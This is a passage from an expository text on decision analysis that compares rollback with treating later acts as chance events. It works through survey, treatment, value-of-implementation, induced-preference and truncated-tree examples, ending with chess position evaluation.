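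With little or no preparation, the subjects produced grossly oversimplified models. Extensive preparation produced sound models but took so much work that it reduced the advantage over a full tree. Moderate preparation gave the best balance. Ulvila and colleagues concluded that Step-Through, properly used, saves over half the work of a full tree of similar complexity if the tree has ten or more levels.

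Five trials without a control group are weak evidence for such a definite figure, and the report acknowledges that its test was less rigorous than a controlled experiment. The test also measured effort and the quality of the model, so it doesn't show whether anyone made a better decision.

They also had reservations about Step-Through because it took a good deal of money and time and needed the close involvement of both the decision maker and a trained analyst. Their computer program made users remember the details of each path, which encouraged them to keep the paths short. Step-Through was also a poor way to compare complete strategies. An instruction for a later act applies only when a path reaches the situation it covers, and few paths will reach any particular situation, so the samples would have to be impractically large.

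They therefore advised analysts to try something less demanding first, such as direct probabilities, and thought that Step-Through might be most useful as preparation. After following a few paths, a decision maker has a better idea of what an option could lead to and may find it easier to answer a broad question about it. They also describe a modal version for this purpose, with one path for each option and the most likely result at every step. They had occasionally used it before asking for direct probabilities, and thought that it helped. The modal version would be risky as a method of valuation, because an option with a 40 per cent chance of disaster could look safe. *Step-through simulation* (Ulvila and Brown 1978) later presented the method and its preliminary test in an academic journal.

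### Brown's applications

In *Heresy in Decision Analysis*, Brown claimed that simpler approaches such as the acts-as-events model had been successfully applied to many real decisions. He repeated the claim in his final report to the Office of Naval Research without naming any of the decisions, so it is hard to check.

The final report lists other applied work by Decisions and Designs, including a study that compared strategies for getting more oil from a Middle Eastern country. Brown writes that Harvard Business School used a version of this study to train managers. Kelly and Peterson describe a model with three negotiating strategies, ranging from no change in American policy to a radical change. The analysts valued each strategy by its effects on the balance of payments, on relations with Europe and Japan, on relations with Israel and pro-Israeli opinion at home, and on other oil producers.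 Kelly and Peterson mention no later American decisions in the model, though any of the strategies would have led to some. If the analysts left these decisions out, they had to allow for them when estimating the four effects. The study favoured a moderate change in policy. It is evidence that officials found such a model usable, but it doesn't show whether the analysts allowed for later decisions correctly.

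Brown expected the work on later acts to have a major impact on the practice of decision analysis if its claims held up. He cited the 1978 article years later in a memoir, *Working with Policy Makers on Their Choices*.

### When two figures disagree

An analyst who uses more than one method will often get different figures, such as the 20 and the 27 for the survey branch. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) worked out a way to reconcile such figures in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, but only for probabilities. The general problem, which includes utilities, was still in unpublished notes when Brown wrote his final report in May 1978. Brown and Lindley (1978) returned to it in July in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*.

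If two readings x and y have typical errors s and t, and the errors are unrelated, the least-squares compromise is

m = (x / s² + y / t²) / (1 / s² + 1 / t²)

With errors of 2 for the calculated figure and 4 for the direct one, this gave the compromise of 25.6 in the previous section. But an error of 2 is optimistic if the calculated figure depends on an act probability. The survey branch is worth 59 if the firm launches and −5 if it holds back, so with p for the probability of launching, its value is 64p − 5. If p could easily be wrong by 0.1, the calculated figure could easily be wrong by 6.4. The direct figure is now the more reliable of the two, and the compromise is

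(27 / 6.4² + 20 / 4²) / (1 / 6.4² + 1 / 4²) ≈ 22

To agree with this, the director would have to lower p from 0.5 to about 0.42.

That correction could be in the wrong direction. Suppose the director said 20 because he remembers that his colleagues launch about 32 per cent of the time after bad news. The probability of a launch, p, is then 0.66, and the branch is worth only about 33 if the firm launches, because more of its launches are of poor products. The formula lowers p when it should raise it, because it keeps 59 fixed and adjusts only p. But a firm that launches more often than the director thought will usually be launching worse products too, so 59 may also be wrong. The analyst should therefore ask the director why he gave each figure before trying to average them.

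The least-squares rule also has trouble with readings that are far apart. It gives them the same weights whether they differ by 1 or by 100, although a very large gap suggests that one of them is wrong. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* (1983), which deals with several people's opinions about one quantity, recommends replacing the usual normal distributions with t-distributions, which treat large errors as less improbable. The compromise can then stay close to one opinion and largely disregard another.

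There is some evidence that averaging across people works for probabilities. Brown summarises experiments, carried out with staff at Duke University, on ways for a group to form a probability distribution. Earlier studies had found that the average of the members' distributions usually beat almost every individual's. The new experiments tested whether having the members interact would improve on this, and found no difference between the procedures. The firm could therefore ask all its directors how likely a launch is and take the average. This would reduce their individual errors, but an error they all share, such as overestimating their willingness to drop the product, would remain.

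Sometimes the director doesn't need to settle on one figure. The analyst can ask for ranges and look for values that fit all of them. If the director puts p between 0.4 and 0.6 and is confident about the 59, the calculated value of the branch lies between 20.6 and 33.4. If he directly values the branch at between 16 and 24, the two ranges overlap from 20.6 to 24. Every value in that overlap is higher than the 10 from launching at once, so the firm should buy the survey.

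## When does rollback mislead, and when does treating later acts as chance events mislead?

Brown complained in *Heresy in Decision Analysis* that analysts' attempts at rollback often fail, and that these failures had critically flawed much of the decision analysis of his day. A decision tree seldom contains everything that will shape a later act. The acts-as-events model doesn't need a full list of these influences, and Brown thought it depended less on restrictive assumptions.

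Some health economists have the opposite complaint, that analysts too often model later treatment decisions as chance events when they should be working out the best treatment.

### Two failures of rollback

Rollback values the firm's survey branch at 27, against 10 for launching at once. Suppose that the directors will certainly launch after a favourable verdict and will launch with probability 0.8 after an unfavourable one. They have no good reason for this. They know nothing about the product except the verdict, so a launch after bad news is still worth −44. For these directors the survey branch is worth

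0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 0.8 × (−44) − 5 = 9.4

The firm would do slightly better to launch at once. If q is the probability that the directors launch after an unfavourable verdict, the branch is worth 27 − 22q, which is more than 10 when q is below about 0.77. The analyst therefore needs to judge only whether q is above or below that figure.

In the second case the directors behave perfectly, but the tree omits information they will have. Suppose a foreign company is about to sell the same product abroad, and the firm will learn from those sales, for certain and for free, whether the product is good before it has to decide on its own launch. If the firm doesn't buy the survey, it can wait and launch only a good product, so that branch is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. If it buys the survey, it will do the same and be 5 poorer, so that branch is worth 45. An analyst who left the foreign sales out of the tree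 would still compare 27 with 10 and recommend a useless survey.

Less reliable information can have the same effect. The trade press reviews from the earlier example are right with probability 0.8, and the firm will see them whether or not it buys the survey. It can expect 0.5 × 64 = 32 by following the reviews alone. With both sources, it can expect 33.6 before the cost of the survey and 28.6 after it. The survey adds only 1.6 before its cost because the reviews already provide most of the benefit it would bring.

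The acts-as-events model can account for the foreign sales without showing them in the tree. A director who knows how the firm works might say that the firm will launch about half the time, and only if the product is good. This gives 50 without the survey and 45 with it. But the analyst has to ask the director about both branches. In the original tree, the branch without the survey goes straight to a launch worth 10, and it is easy to forget that a firm without a survey can also wait and learn. An analyst who used the director's forecast only for the survey branch would compare 45 with 10 and wrongly buy the survey.

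In all these cases rollback made the survey look too attractive, whereas Kelly and Peterson complained of the opposite error. Rollback can undervalue information when the tree omits something the firm could do with it. Suppose a competitor will pay 10 for the rights to the product at any time before the launch and will never see the verdict. Without the survey, launching and selling are both worth 10. With it, the firm can launch after good news and sell after bad news, which is worth 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 32. The survey adds 22, but a tree without the sale would show a gain of only 17.

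For a single branch, the direction of the error is easier to predict. If the tree is complete, rollback gives the highest expected utility the agent could achieve, so bad habits can only lower the true value. If the agent will choose well but the tree omits free information or extra options, the true value can only be higher. For a firm with bad habits and an incomplete tree, the rollback value could be too high or too low. Choosing between two branches also depends on the difference in their values, and errors in the same direction need not cancel out.

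Kelly and Peterson used the upper limit in a study of Cyprus, where American officials would have to decide whether to evacuate personnel if fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. They worked out what perfect information about the fighting would be worth for that decision, and concluded that extra intelligence collection should not cost more than $360,000. The limit would still hold if officials ignored the resulting report, because they would get less out of it. But it applies only to the evacuation, and a report that helped with other decisions could be worth more.

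### When act probabilities stay fixed

RTI, an American research institute, describes a workshop on the opposite mistake in pharmacoeconomics, which studies whether drugs are worth their cost. Most problems in this field involve a series of treatments, but analysts rarely model the later treatment choices as decisions. The presenters argue that modeling them as chance events can lead to a poor choice of first treatment and to errors in *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst changes one input at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

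The description of the workshop has no figures, but the survey shows how the sensitivity analysis goes wrong. A firm that follows the survey launches with probability 0.5. Suppose the analyst wants to know what would happen if the survey were no better than tossing a coin. A launch would then reveal nothing about the product, so it would be worth 10 − 5 = 5. If the analyst makes this change but keeps the act probability at 0.5, the survey branch is worth

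0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0

A firm that had learned nothing would launch anyway and get 5. This is the same sum as in the uninformed launch case, but the error here is an out-of-date probability rather than a wrong utility.

This error is harmless, since the firm should reject a branch worth 0 or 5 when launching at once is worth 10. A worse error occurs when the survey improves. Suppose the original survey was correct with probability only 0.55. Launching would be worth 1 even after an unfavourable verdict, so the firm would always launch, and the analyst would record an act probability of 1 and a value of 5 for the survey branch. The agency then offers, for the same price, a survey that is correct with probability 0.8. If the analyst leaves the act probability at 1, the calculated value is still 5, and the firm turns down a survey that would be worth 27 if it followed the verdict.

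Fixed probabilities can also build bad later decisions into the choice between first treatments. Suppose that patients can start with tablets or injections, and that a cure is worth 10. If the first treatment fails, the doctor can operate or continue with other drugs:

| First treatment | Chance of a cure | Surgery after failure | Other drugs after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
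| Injections | 0.5 | 7 | 1 |

Hospital records show that doctors operate on half of the patients whose first treatment fails, regardless of their prospects. If the analyst treats surgery as an event with probability 0.5, tablets are worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 7.4 and injections are worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so tablets look better. Under rollback, the doctor always operates after a failure, so tablets are worth 7.6 and injections 8.5. The best course is to start with injections and operate if they fail. An analyst who treats surgery as a chance event misses this plan by assuming that half of the patients whose injections fail will get the wrong second treatment.

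But if doctors will carry on as before, tablets are the better first treatment. Injections are better only if doctors operate after more than about 65 per cent of failures. The choice depends on whether the analysis can change what doctors do later. The analyst must also check how doctors chose patients for surgery in the past. If they operated on the fittest, the records would overstate how well surgery would work for everyone else, and a rollback based on those records would favour surgery too often.

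The RTI workshop extends its argument to Markov models, in which patients move between states of health with given probabilities. It recommends Markov decision models, which also include a choice of treatments in each state and find the best choice. These models address the complaint about poor later decisions, but they do not show how many doctors will follow the recommended treatment.

### The value of information and the value of implementation

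Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) regularly faced this problem, because it advised the health service on which treatments were worth their cost but could not make doctors follow its guidance. *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information* (Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher, 2008) separates the benefit of knowing more about a treatment from the benefit of getting doctors to act on what is known.

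They measure implementation by the proportion of eligible patients who get a treatment. Implementation is perfect if every eligible patient gets a treatment that is worth its cost and nobody gets one that isn't. They measure the value of a treatment by its *net benefit*, the money value of the health gained minus the cost. Their unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is, and they value each one at £30,000. There are then four values to calculate:

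| | Current information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Current implementation | A = Σ over j of r(j) × E NB(j, θ) | B = E [ Σ over j of r′(j) × NB(j, θ) ] |
| Perfect implementation | C = max over j of E NB(j, θ) | D = E [ max over j of NB(j, θ) ] |

In this table, j is a treatment, θ stands for the uncertain facts about the treatments, and NB is net benefit. The proportion of patients who get treatment j is r(j) now and r′(j) after the research. The top row is an acts-as-events model, which assigns probabilities to the doctors' choices. The bottom row is rollback, which assumes they choose the best treatment every time.

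The value of perfect information is D − C, and the value of perfect implementation is C − A. Fenwick and colleagues call B − A the *realizable* value of information, because research would achieve this much without a separate effort to change practice.

One of their cases is orlistat, a drug for obesity that about half of eligible patients were getting. A, B, C and D were £82, £82, £163 and £187 per patient. Perfect information would therefore add £24 per patient and perfect implementation £81. Over about 83,000 patients, this came to £2.0 million for information and £6.8 million for implementation. They applied the method to two other treatments that NICE had considered:

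| | Current practice | Value of perfect information | Value of perfect implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat for obesity | 50% get it and all should | £2.0 million | £6.8 million |
| Zanamivir for influenza | 0.3% get it and all should | £5.6 million | £6.6 million |
| Preventive removal of wisdom teeth | 80% get it and none should | 0 | £5.7 million |

These are upper limits on what would be worth spending. For wisdom teeth, the evidence already showed that dentists and surgeons should leave healthy ones alone, so more research would have wasted money, while changing their behaviour could have been worth millions. Fenwick and colleagues used simplified models and offered the cases only to illustrate the method.

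A and B are equal for orlistat because the main analysis assumes that research alone leaves uptake unchanged. If the same proportion of patients will get the drug whatever the research finds, the findings cannot improve anyone's treatment, so their realizable value is zero. For the same reason, the survey has no value to the directors who always launch.

When Fenwick and colleagues relax this assumption, research can do harm. If a confusing trial report reduced uptake of orlistat from 50 to 30 per cent, B would fall to about £49 and the realizable value would be −£33 per patient. They also suggest that doctors who consider only whether a treatment works may use it more after a trial confirms that it does, even if the trial also shows that it isn't worth its cost.

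They are wrong, though, that if uptake rises to 100 per cent after the research, the realizable value equals the value of perfect information, which is £24 per patient. By their formulas, if every patient gets orlistat whatever the research finds, B is £163 and the realizable value is £81. If doctors give each patient whichever treatment the research favours, B is £187 and the realizable value is £105. Both realizable values include the £81 that doctors could have gained without research by acting on what they already knew. Earlier "payback" methods, which valued a trial by its likely effect on medical practice, had similarly mixed up the gain from new information with the gain from acting on existing knowledge. Fenwick and colleagues object that research may be an expensive way to change what doctors do.

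The same table is useful for the firm whose directors launch 80 per cent of the time after bad news:

| | No survey | Survey, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| The directors follow their habits | 10 | 14.4 |
| The directors take the best act | 10 | 32 |

With the directors' present habits, the survey adds 4.4 and costs 5, so it isn't worth buying. Suppose the firm could also pay 10 for an adviser who would make sure that the directors followed the survey's verdict. Without the survey, the adviser would be worth nothing. An analyst who assessed the two purchases separately would therefore reject both, even though together they add 22 and cost 15.

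Brown describes related work on what a decision analysis is worth to the person who pays for it. One approach estimates how much the analysis would reduce the *expected irrationality cost*, the loss a person can expect from not choosing the option that unlimited, faultless analysis would recommend. Once the firm has ordered the survey, its corresponding loss is 32 − 14.4 = 17.6, which is the most it should then pay for the adviser.

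Health economists have since taken up the method. *Value of information and value of implementation* (Hoomans, Fenwick and colleagues, 2008) applied it to advanced prostate cancer. *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) gave a framework for correcting the value of research for imperfect uptake. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) divided the loss from poor implementation into parts due to slow, low and delayed uptake. A scoping review, *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations* (2024), found 16 studies that used Fenwick and colleagues' approach, more than used any other type of method.

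A recent application concerns icosapent ethyl, a drug that reduces the risk of further heart attacks and strokes in some patients who already take statins. Sweden has paid for it since 2022, but few patients get it. *Expected value of implementation of icosapent ethyl in Sweden* (Eklund, Levin and Bernfort, 2025) estimates that about 14,000 patients should start the drug over five years and that only 866 will on current trends. Each patient gains 0.27 QALYs, worth 135,000 Swedish kronor at the study's rate, for an extra cost of about 116,000 kronor. The net benefit is about 19,000 kronor per patient, so treating the 13,105 patients who would otherwise miss out has a net benefit of about 249 million kronor, equivalent to 497 QALYs. Raising every region to the level of the best one would achieve 88 of those QALYs.

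This figure depends heavily on how well the drug works. The placebo in the main trial contained mineral oil, which may have harmed the control group and made the drug look better than it is. Eklund and colleagues allow for this by assuming 6 per cent fewer heart attacks and similar events in the control group. With an adjustment of 3 per cent, which European and American regulators thought more likely, the net benefit per patient would be about 49,000 kronor and the total about 650 million. A health service deciding how much to spend on uptake might therefore also want to know the value of better evidence, but the study estimates only the value of implementation.

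### Choosing a model

Rollback suits decisions with few later acts, where the tree contains the main information that will arrive and the people who act on it will want to choose well. It is also the right method for writing a treatment guideline or a company policy, because these should set out what people ought to do later, which a forecast based on their present habits would not show. If the analyst doubts that people will follow the policy, the four values of Fenwick and colleagues show how much is at stake.

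The acts-as-events model is better for long sequences of later acts, for acts that other people will choose, and for organisations that have made many similar decisions before. It works only if conditions stay roughly as they were when the organisation made those decisions. Whether an agent should treat its own bad habits as fixed in this way or plan to overcome them is a separate, disputed question.

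An act probability between zero and one can lead to opposite decisions depending on its cause, so the analyst needs to know the cause. Suppose a director says the firm launches after 32 per cent of unfavourable verdicts. If this is just a bad habit, the firm should still buy the survey, because the survey branch is worth about twice as much as launching at once. If the firm launches because good reviews have come in, it should rely on the reviews and not buy the survey.

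If the analyst plans to vary the inputs, a rule for the later act is safer than a fixed probability. For example, the stubborn directors might launch for certain if launching has a positive expected utility, and with probability 0.8 otherwise. With the original survey, this rule gives 9.4, as before. With a survey no better than a coin toss, launching is worth 10 after either verdict, so the directors always launch and the branch is worth the correct 5. Under this rule, the directors should buy a survey at this price only if it is correct with a probability above about 0.83, while for a firm that follows its surveys 0.61 is enough.

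## Can the rest of a decision tree be replaced by one number?

An analyst who averages out later acts stops drawing the tree at some point and writes a utility there. That number replaces the *continuation*, the part of the problem after that point. Rollback makes the same replacement at every step.

For the firm, let p be the probability that the product is good at the moment when the directors decide on the launch. Launching is worth 100p − 80(1 − p), or 180p − 80, and holding back is worth 0. If the directors choose the better act, the chance to launch is worth

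V(p) = max(0, 180p − 80)

The firm launches when p is above 4/9 (about 0.44). An analyst who knows p can replace the launch and everything after it with V(p) without losing anything.

The analyst cannot give the uncertain product a fixed utility. Suppose that it is as likely to be good as bad. If the firm finds out which before it decides on the launch, its position is worth 50, as in the case of the foreign sales. If it finds out only afterwards, its position is worth V(0.5) = 10. If it gets the survey result first, its position is worth 32 before subtracting the cost of the survey. The odds and the payoffs are the same in all three cases, so to value an even chance of a good product, the analyst has to know where in the tree the firm holds that chance and what the firm will learn before it acts.

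### Why earlier news is worth more

The same thing happens with any number of states and later acts. If p(s) is the probability of state s when the agent chooses its later act b, the continuation is worth

V(p) = max over b of Σ over s of p(s) × u(b, s)

The expected utility of each act is linear in the probabilities, so for the firm it plots as a straight line against p. V follows whichever line is highest. A function of this kind is *convex*, which means that a straight line joining two points on its graph never runs below the graph. In symbols, if the agent's probabilities will turn out to be p with chance k and q with chance 1 − k, then

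V(kp + (1 − k)q) ≤ k V(p) + (1 − k) V(q)

This restates the earlier result about free experiments for a continuation. The left side is the continuation's value without the news, and the right side is its average value with the news. For the survey, the two sides differ by 32 − 10 = 22.

### An apparent breach of the independence axiom

Expected utility theory rests partly on the *independence axiom*, which says that if an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, it should also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability k and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability k and C otherwise. The usual argument is that if C comes up, it makes no difference which one the agent picked, and if C doesn't come up, the choice was just between A and B.

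The firm can seem to break this axiom. Suppose a dealer offers it the rights to one of two products, and an observer sees which offer it takes but knows nothing about the launch decision. Offer A is a product that is certainly bad, plus 1 in cash at the end. Offer B is a product that is good with probability 0.4. The firm would launch neither product, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and it takes A.

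Now let C be a product that is certainly good. The dealer tosses a coin to decide whether the firm gets C or the offer it picked. The value of each choice depends on when the firm sees the coin:

| | Firm picks A | Firm picks B |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | 1 | 0 |
| Coin seen before the launch decision | 50.5 | 50 |
| Coin seen after the launch decision | 10.5 | 46 |

In the bottom row, the firm must decide whether to launch without knowing which product it has. If it picked A, launching is worth 0.5 × (−80 + 1) + 0.5 × 100 = 10.5. If it picked B, the product is good with probability 0.7, and launching is worth 46. The firm therefore switches from A to B, which the axiom forbids.

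Yet the firm has maximised expected utility throughout. The usual argument for the axiom fails because the coin changes what the firm does. It would have shelved product B, but it launches the unknown product, so the chance that B is good now matters. The firm's preferences over complete policies, each consisting of an offer and a launch decision, satisfy the axiom. The violation arises from treating the dealer's offers as final outcomes when the firm still has to decide whether to launch.

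### Income and spending

Economists call the firm's preferences between the dealer's offers *induced preferences*, because they come from what the firm will do later and how much it will like the results. The idea grew out of work on income. Mossin (1969), in *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context*, and Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, studied people who may have to decide how much to spend before they know what they will earn. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) reports the earlier literature's conclusion that if a person has to make such decisions while waiting for a lottery's outcome, the lottery's utility will not equal its expected utility.

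For example, suppose a woman has 100 to spend over two years and an even chance of a bonus of 100 in the second year. Her utility each year is the square root of what she spends, and savings earn no interest. If she knows the bonus is coming, she spends 100 each year, for a total utility of 20. If she knows it isn't, she spends 50 each year, for a total of about 14.1. If she doesn't know yet but will learn today, her expected utility is about 17.1. If she learns only in the second year, she does best to spend about 63.5 in the first, and her expected utility falls to about 16.8. She would exchange the uncertain bonus for a certain one of about 46 if she could learn the result today, but for only about 42 if she had to wait. No utility function that depends only on the size of the bonus can produce both amounts.

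Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, analysed induced preferences more generally, and Machina (1984), in *Temporal Risk and the Nature of Induced Preferences*, studied a slightly wider class of them. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, still regarded the failure of linearity as an unsettled problem raised by Kreps and Porteus. Kraus and Sagi proposed a theory in which an agent's tastes can change and the range of tastes the agent might end up with narrows over time.

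### Wanting to know for its own sake

The woman with the bonus wants early news because she can use it. If she had no savings and could not borrow, she would spend her income as it came, with or without the news. She might still want to know early, perhaps to end the suspense. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for people who care about timing in this way.

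In a simple two-stage version, let x be the agent's expected utility after the first stage, and let φ be an increasing function. The agent values the prospect at the average of φ(x) if the news arrives in the first stage, and at φ of the average x if it arrives in the second. The agent therefore prefers early news if φ is convex and late news if φ is concave. If φ is linear, the agent is indifferent, as in the ordinary theory. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (1979), Kreps and Porteus extended this to sequences of decisions and showed that backward recursion still works. A single number can therefore replace a continuation even for these agents, but the analyst must apply φ at the date when the news arrives.

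An observer may find it hard to tell suspense from planning. Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, prove that a wide class of preferences for early news can be read as if the agent takes some unobserved act between the first piece of news and the second. The reason is easy to see from V(p). Any convex curve is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, and each line could be the expected utility of a hidden act. (For people who prefer late news, they imagine that a hostile nature picks the act, so that it pays to keep nature in the dark.)

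The hidden act may just be thinking. Ergin and Sarver discuss pupils in New York and Boston, who rank high schools before a central procedure assigns them places. Suppose that a pupil has a sure place at one school and can get into another only if a rival doesn't want to go there. The effort of comparing the schools properly lowers her utility by 2, but the comparison raises it by 3 if both are open to her, which has a probability of 0.5. If she must rank them without knowing whether both are open, the comparison is worth 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5, so she doesn't make it. If she knows first, she compares them only when both are open, which is worth 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. A tree that leaves out the effort of deliberation would value the two situations incorrectly, even if it contained every school and every probability.

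### The passive agent

In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1993) identifies a related gap in how people apply expected utility to events. The obvious way to value a situation is to average the utilities of the possible worlds, weighting each by its probability given that situation. Pearl objects that this treats the agent as "totally passive", as if it would just wait to see which world came about. In his example, the agent hears that Joe has gone to get his gun. The outlook is poor for anyone who stays put, but the agent may be able to leave in the next taxi.

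Suppose that getting shot has a utility of 0 and escaping has a utility of 100, that an agent who stays has an even chance of each, and that leaving in the taxi is safe but reduces utility by 5. The passive calculation gives the situation a value of 50. An agent who will certainly leave should value it at 95, and one who thinks it has a 0.8 chance of leaving in time should value it at 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86. The average over worlds in Pearl's formula is also 86, as the identity requires, if the probabilities include the agent's own chance of taking the taxi. The mistake is to use probabilities that describe what happens when nobody intervenes.

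Pearl writes that decision analysts avoid it by assuming that the agent will take the best sequence of acts the situation allows. He considers that calculation exhaustive, so he uses a shortcut in his own theory of advice. When we tell someone to get some food, we assume that it will be eaten and not left to rot in the car. Pearl likewise assumes either that no act follows or that the given probabilities and utilities already account for the acts that do. He warns that this won't work for every act. Some acts, such as buying a survey, are worth taking only because they make another act possible.

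### Trees that nobody can draw in full

If the rest of a decision tree is too large to solve, its value has to be estimated. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) asks whether expected utility still makes sense when many of a tree's payoffs are such estimates.

Hammond starts from an ordinary finite tree and cuts it at one or more points. The agent replaces everything after each cut with a real number, which Hammond calls a *subjective evaluation*. This number is the agent's estimate of the expected utility that rollback would have given for the missing part, if the agent had been able to carry it out. Uncut branches keep their original consequences.

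Hammond also allows for surprises, which he represents by "enlivening" the tree. On the line between one point and the next he inserts a fork. With probability h something happens that the original tree left out, and with probability 1 − h the tree continues as before. The value at the fork is

(1 − h) × (value of the original continuation) + h × (value of the new continuation)

If the agent can't describe the new continuation at all, it cuts the tree there and supplies an evaluation. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 0.1 chance of some market upheaval after a favourable verdict, and that its position would then be worth about 30. The directors don't have to say what the upheaval would be. The value after a favourable verdict falls from 64 to 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 30 = 60.6, and the survey branch falls from 27 to 25.3.

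Hammond's main example of a growing tree is the story of Odysseus. Earlier sailors thought they could either pass close to the Sirens' island and get home early, or go round it and get home late. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus that sailors who hear the Sirens stay on the island and die. She then tells him that he can stop his crew's ears with wax, and finally that he can listen himself if the crew tie him to the mast. Each piece of advice adds acts and outcomes that were missing from the previous tree. Hammond points out that theory can't help the sailors who didn't know that anything was missing. If Odysseus could foresee everything, he would have a larger ordinary tree. Hammond's theory is for agents in between, who know that their tree is incomplete and can put a rough value on what it omits.

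Hammond's theorem builds on his earlier results about complete trees. Their central assumption is that behaviour depends only on consequences, so an agent makes the same choices in two trees that offer the same lotteries over consequences. A continuity condition rules out an agent who cares so much about one thing that no gain in anything else could make up for the slightest loss of it. Hammond also requires every state to have a positive probability, because an event with probability zero would leave the agent without guidance if it occurred. Under these assumptions, an agent in a complete tree must maximise expected utility. The new theorem shows that the agent must also do so in finite trees with surprises and cuts, counting the evaluation at each cut as the utility of arriving there.

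Unlike many writers, Hammond doesn't have to assume that agents carry out their plans. He defines behaviour at each point by treating that point as the start of a new tree, so there is no earlier plan for it to conflict with. But the evaluations are supposed to estimate what the best later acts would achieve, and the agent may not choose those acts. Suppose getting home early is worth 10, getting home late 6 and dying −100. By the sailor's utilities before he hears the Sirens, the best act at the island is to sail on, so rollback would value the approach at 10. Yet a sailor who hears them will stay, so the approach is worth −100. The number at the cut has to reflect what he will do, which is what Circe warned him about.

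Often the value of a continuation also depends on what the present choice leaves behind, so one figure isn't enough. Hammond illustrates this with a consumer who must choose her investments before she knows her future needs, or even which goods will exist. In a version with a single asset, she would ideally hold an amount t next year, and holding b costs her w(b − t)²/2 in utility, where w measures how much a miss would hurt. She doesn't know t or w. Since she wants to make the expected cost as small as possible, she should choose

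b = E(wt) / E(w)

If t = 10 with w = 1 and t = 20 with w = 3 are equally likely, she should hold (10 + 60)/4 = 17.5, rather than the average target of 15. As long as the cost keeps this form, she needs only the averages of w and wt to make the best choice now, however complicated next year turns out to be.

### Evaluating a chess position

Hammond's model for this is chess. With perfect play on both sides, every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black, which he scores as 1, 0 and −1. Players can work out the true score only in a few cases, such as when one side can force checkmate soon. Computer tables also cover positions with at most seven pieces, counting the kings. Everywhere else, a player looks a few moves ahead, judges the positions that could arise and works back from those judgements. This is rollback in a truncated tree, although chess has two players and Hammond's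 theorem is about one.

A program can evaluate a position using *Monte Carlo tree search*. It plays out many games from the position, with a controlled amount of randomness in its moves, and averages the final scores. Hammond traces the method to Bruce Abramson's 1987 dissertation, which proposed valuing a position by its expected result under random play. He notes that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, still used this kind of tree search alongside a neural network.

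Abramson's proposal is an acts-as-events model, since it gives every later move a probability, including the player's own. The average result of a simulation is therefore a sound evaluation only if the simulated player chooses roughly as the real one will. The same weakness appeared in the example of the firm whose directors ignore the survey. Suppose a player has 20 legal moves, one of which wins while the rest lose. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result of purely random play is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9, although a competent player will win. Practical programs therefore favour moves that have done well in earlier trials, which brings the estimate closer to the value under good play.

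### Do the numbers fit together?

Hammond accepts that his theorem leaves the evaluations as arbitrary as the utilities and probabilities in the standard theory. It requires an agent to use them in a certain way but doesn't establish which ones are justified. Some combinations can still be ruled out.

The evaluations must all be on one scale. Hammond ensures this by choosing a good consequence and a bad one, giving them fixed utilities, and measuring everything else against them. If a director rates one continuation at 7 out of 10 and values another at 64 in profit, the analyst can't average the two.

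The evaluations must also satisfy the identity. An evaluation made before some expected news must equal the average of the evaluations that could follow it, as long as they all assume the same later habits.

For an agent that will choose well, the convexity of V provides a further test. Suppose a director values the chance to launch, with no more news to come, at 0 when p is 0.2, 40 when p is 0.5 and 64 when p is 0.8. The survey, even if free, would then reduce the value of the firm's position from 40 to 32. But the firm could ignore the verdict, so at least one figure must be wrong. The analyst can apply this test without knowing what later acts the director has in mind, because any figures on a convex curve would be right for some set of acts. Failing the test is not always incoherent, however. An agent that expects to respond badly to news, like the doctors who might use a good drug less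 after a confusing trial report, can rightly value its position more highly without the news.

Errors in the evaluations can make rollback overestimate the value of a later choice, even when the errors average zero. Suppose that two continuations are each worth 50, and that the analyst's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. Rollback picks the higher estimate, which averages about 55.6, and carries the extra 5.6 back to the present choice. This bias grows with the number of continuations. It disappears if each evaluation is the agent's expectation given everything it knows, including how unreliable its first guess is. An analyst can get closer to this by moving each estimate part of the way towards the usual value of similar continuations.

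Evaluations also go out of date. In 2006 the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a game to the program Deep Fritz by overlooking a checkmate in one move, which even a much weaker player would have seen. He said afterwards that he had worked out the line five moves earlier and rechecked it after every move. Hammond attributes the mistake to Kramnik becoming fixed on his plan and failing to update his picture of the game. Hammond therefore advises agents to revise the rest of their decision tree before each new decision, and to correct any faults they have found since the last one.

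## When does the best present choice not depend on the later acts assumed?

Forecasting a later act, or valuing the rest of a problem, takes effort and can go wrong. An analyst could skip this work if the same present option were best whatever the agent did later. The analyst might check this by comparing the options given each later act in turn, but an option can win every comparison and still not be the better choice.

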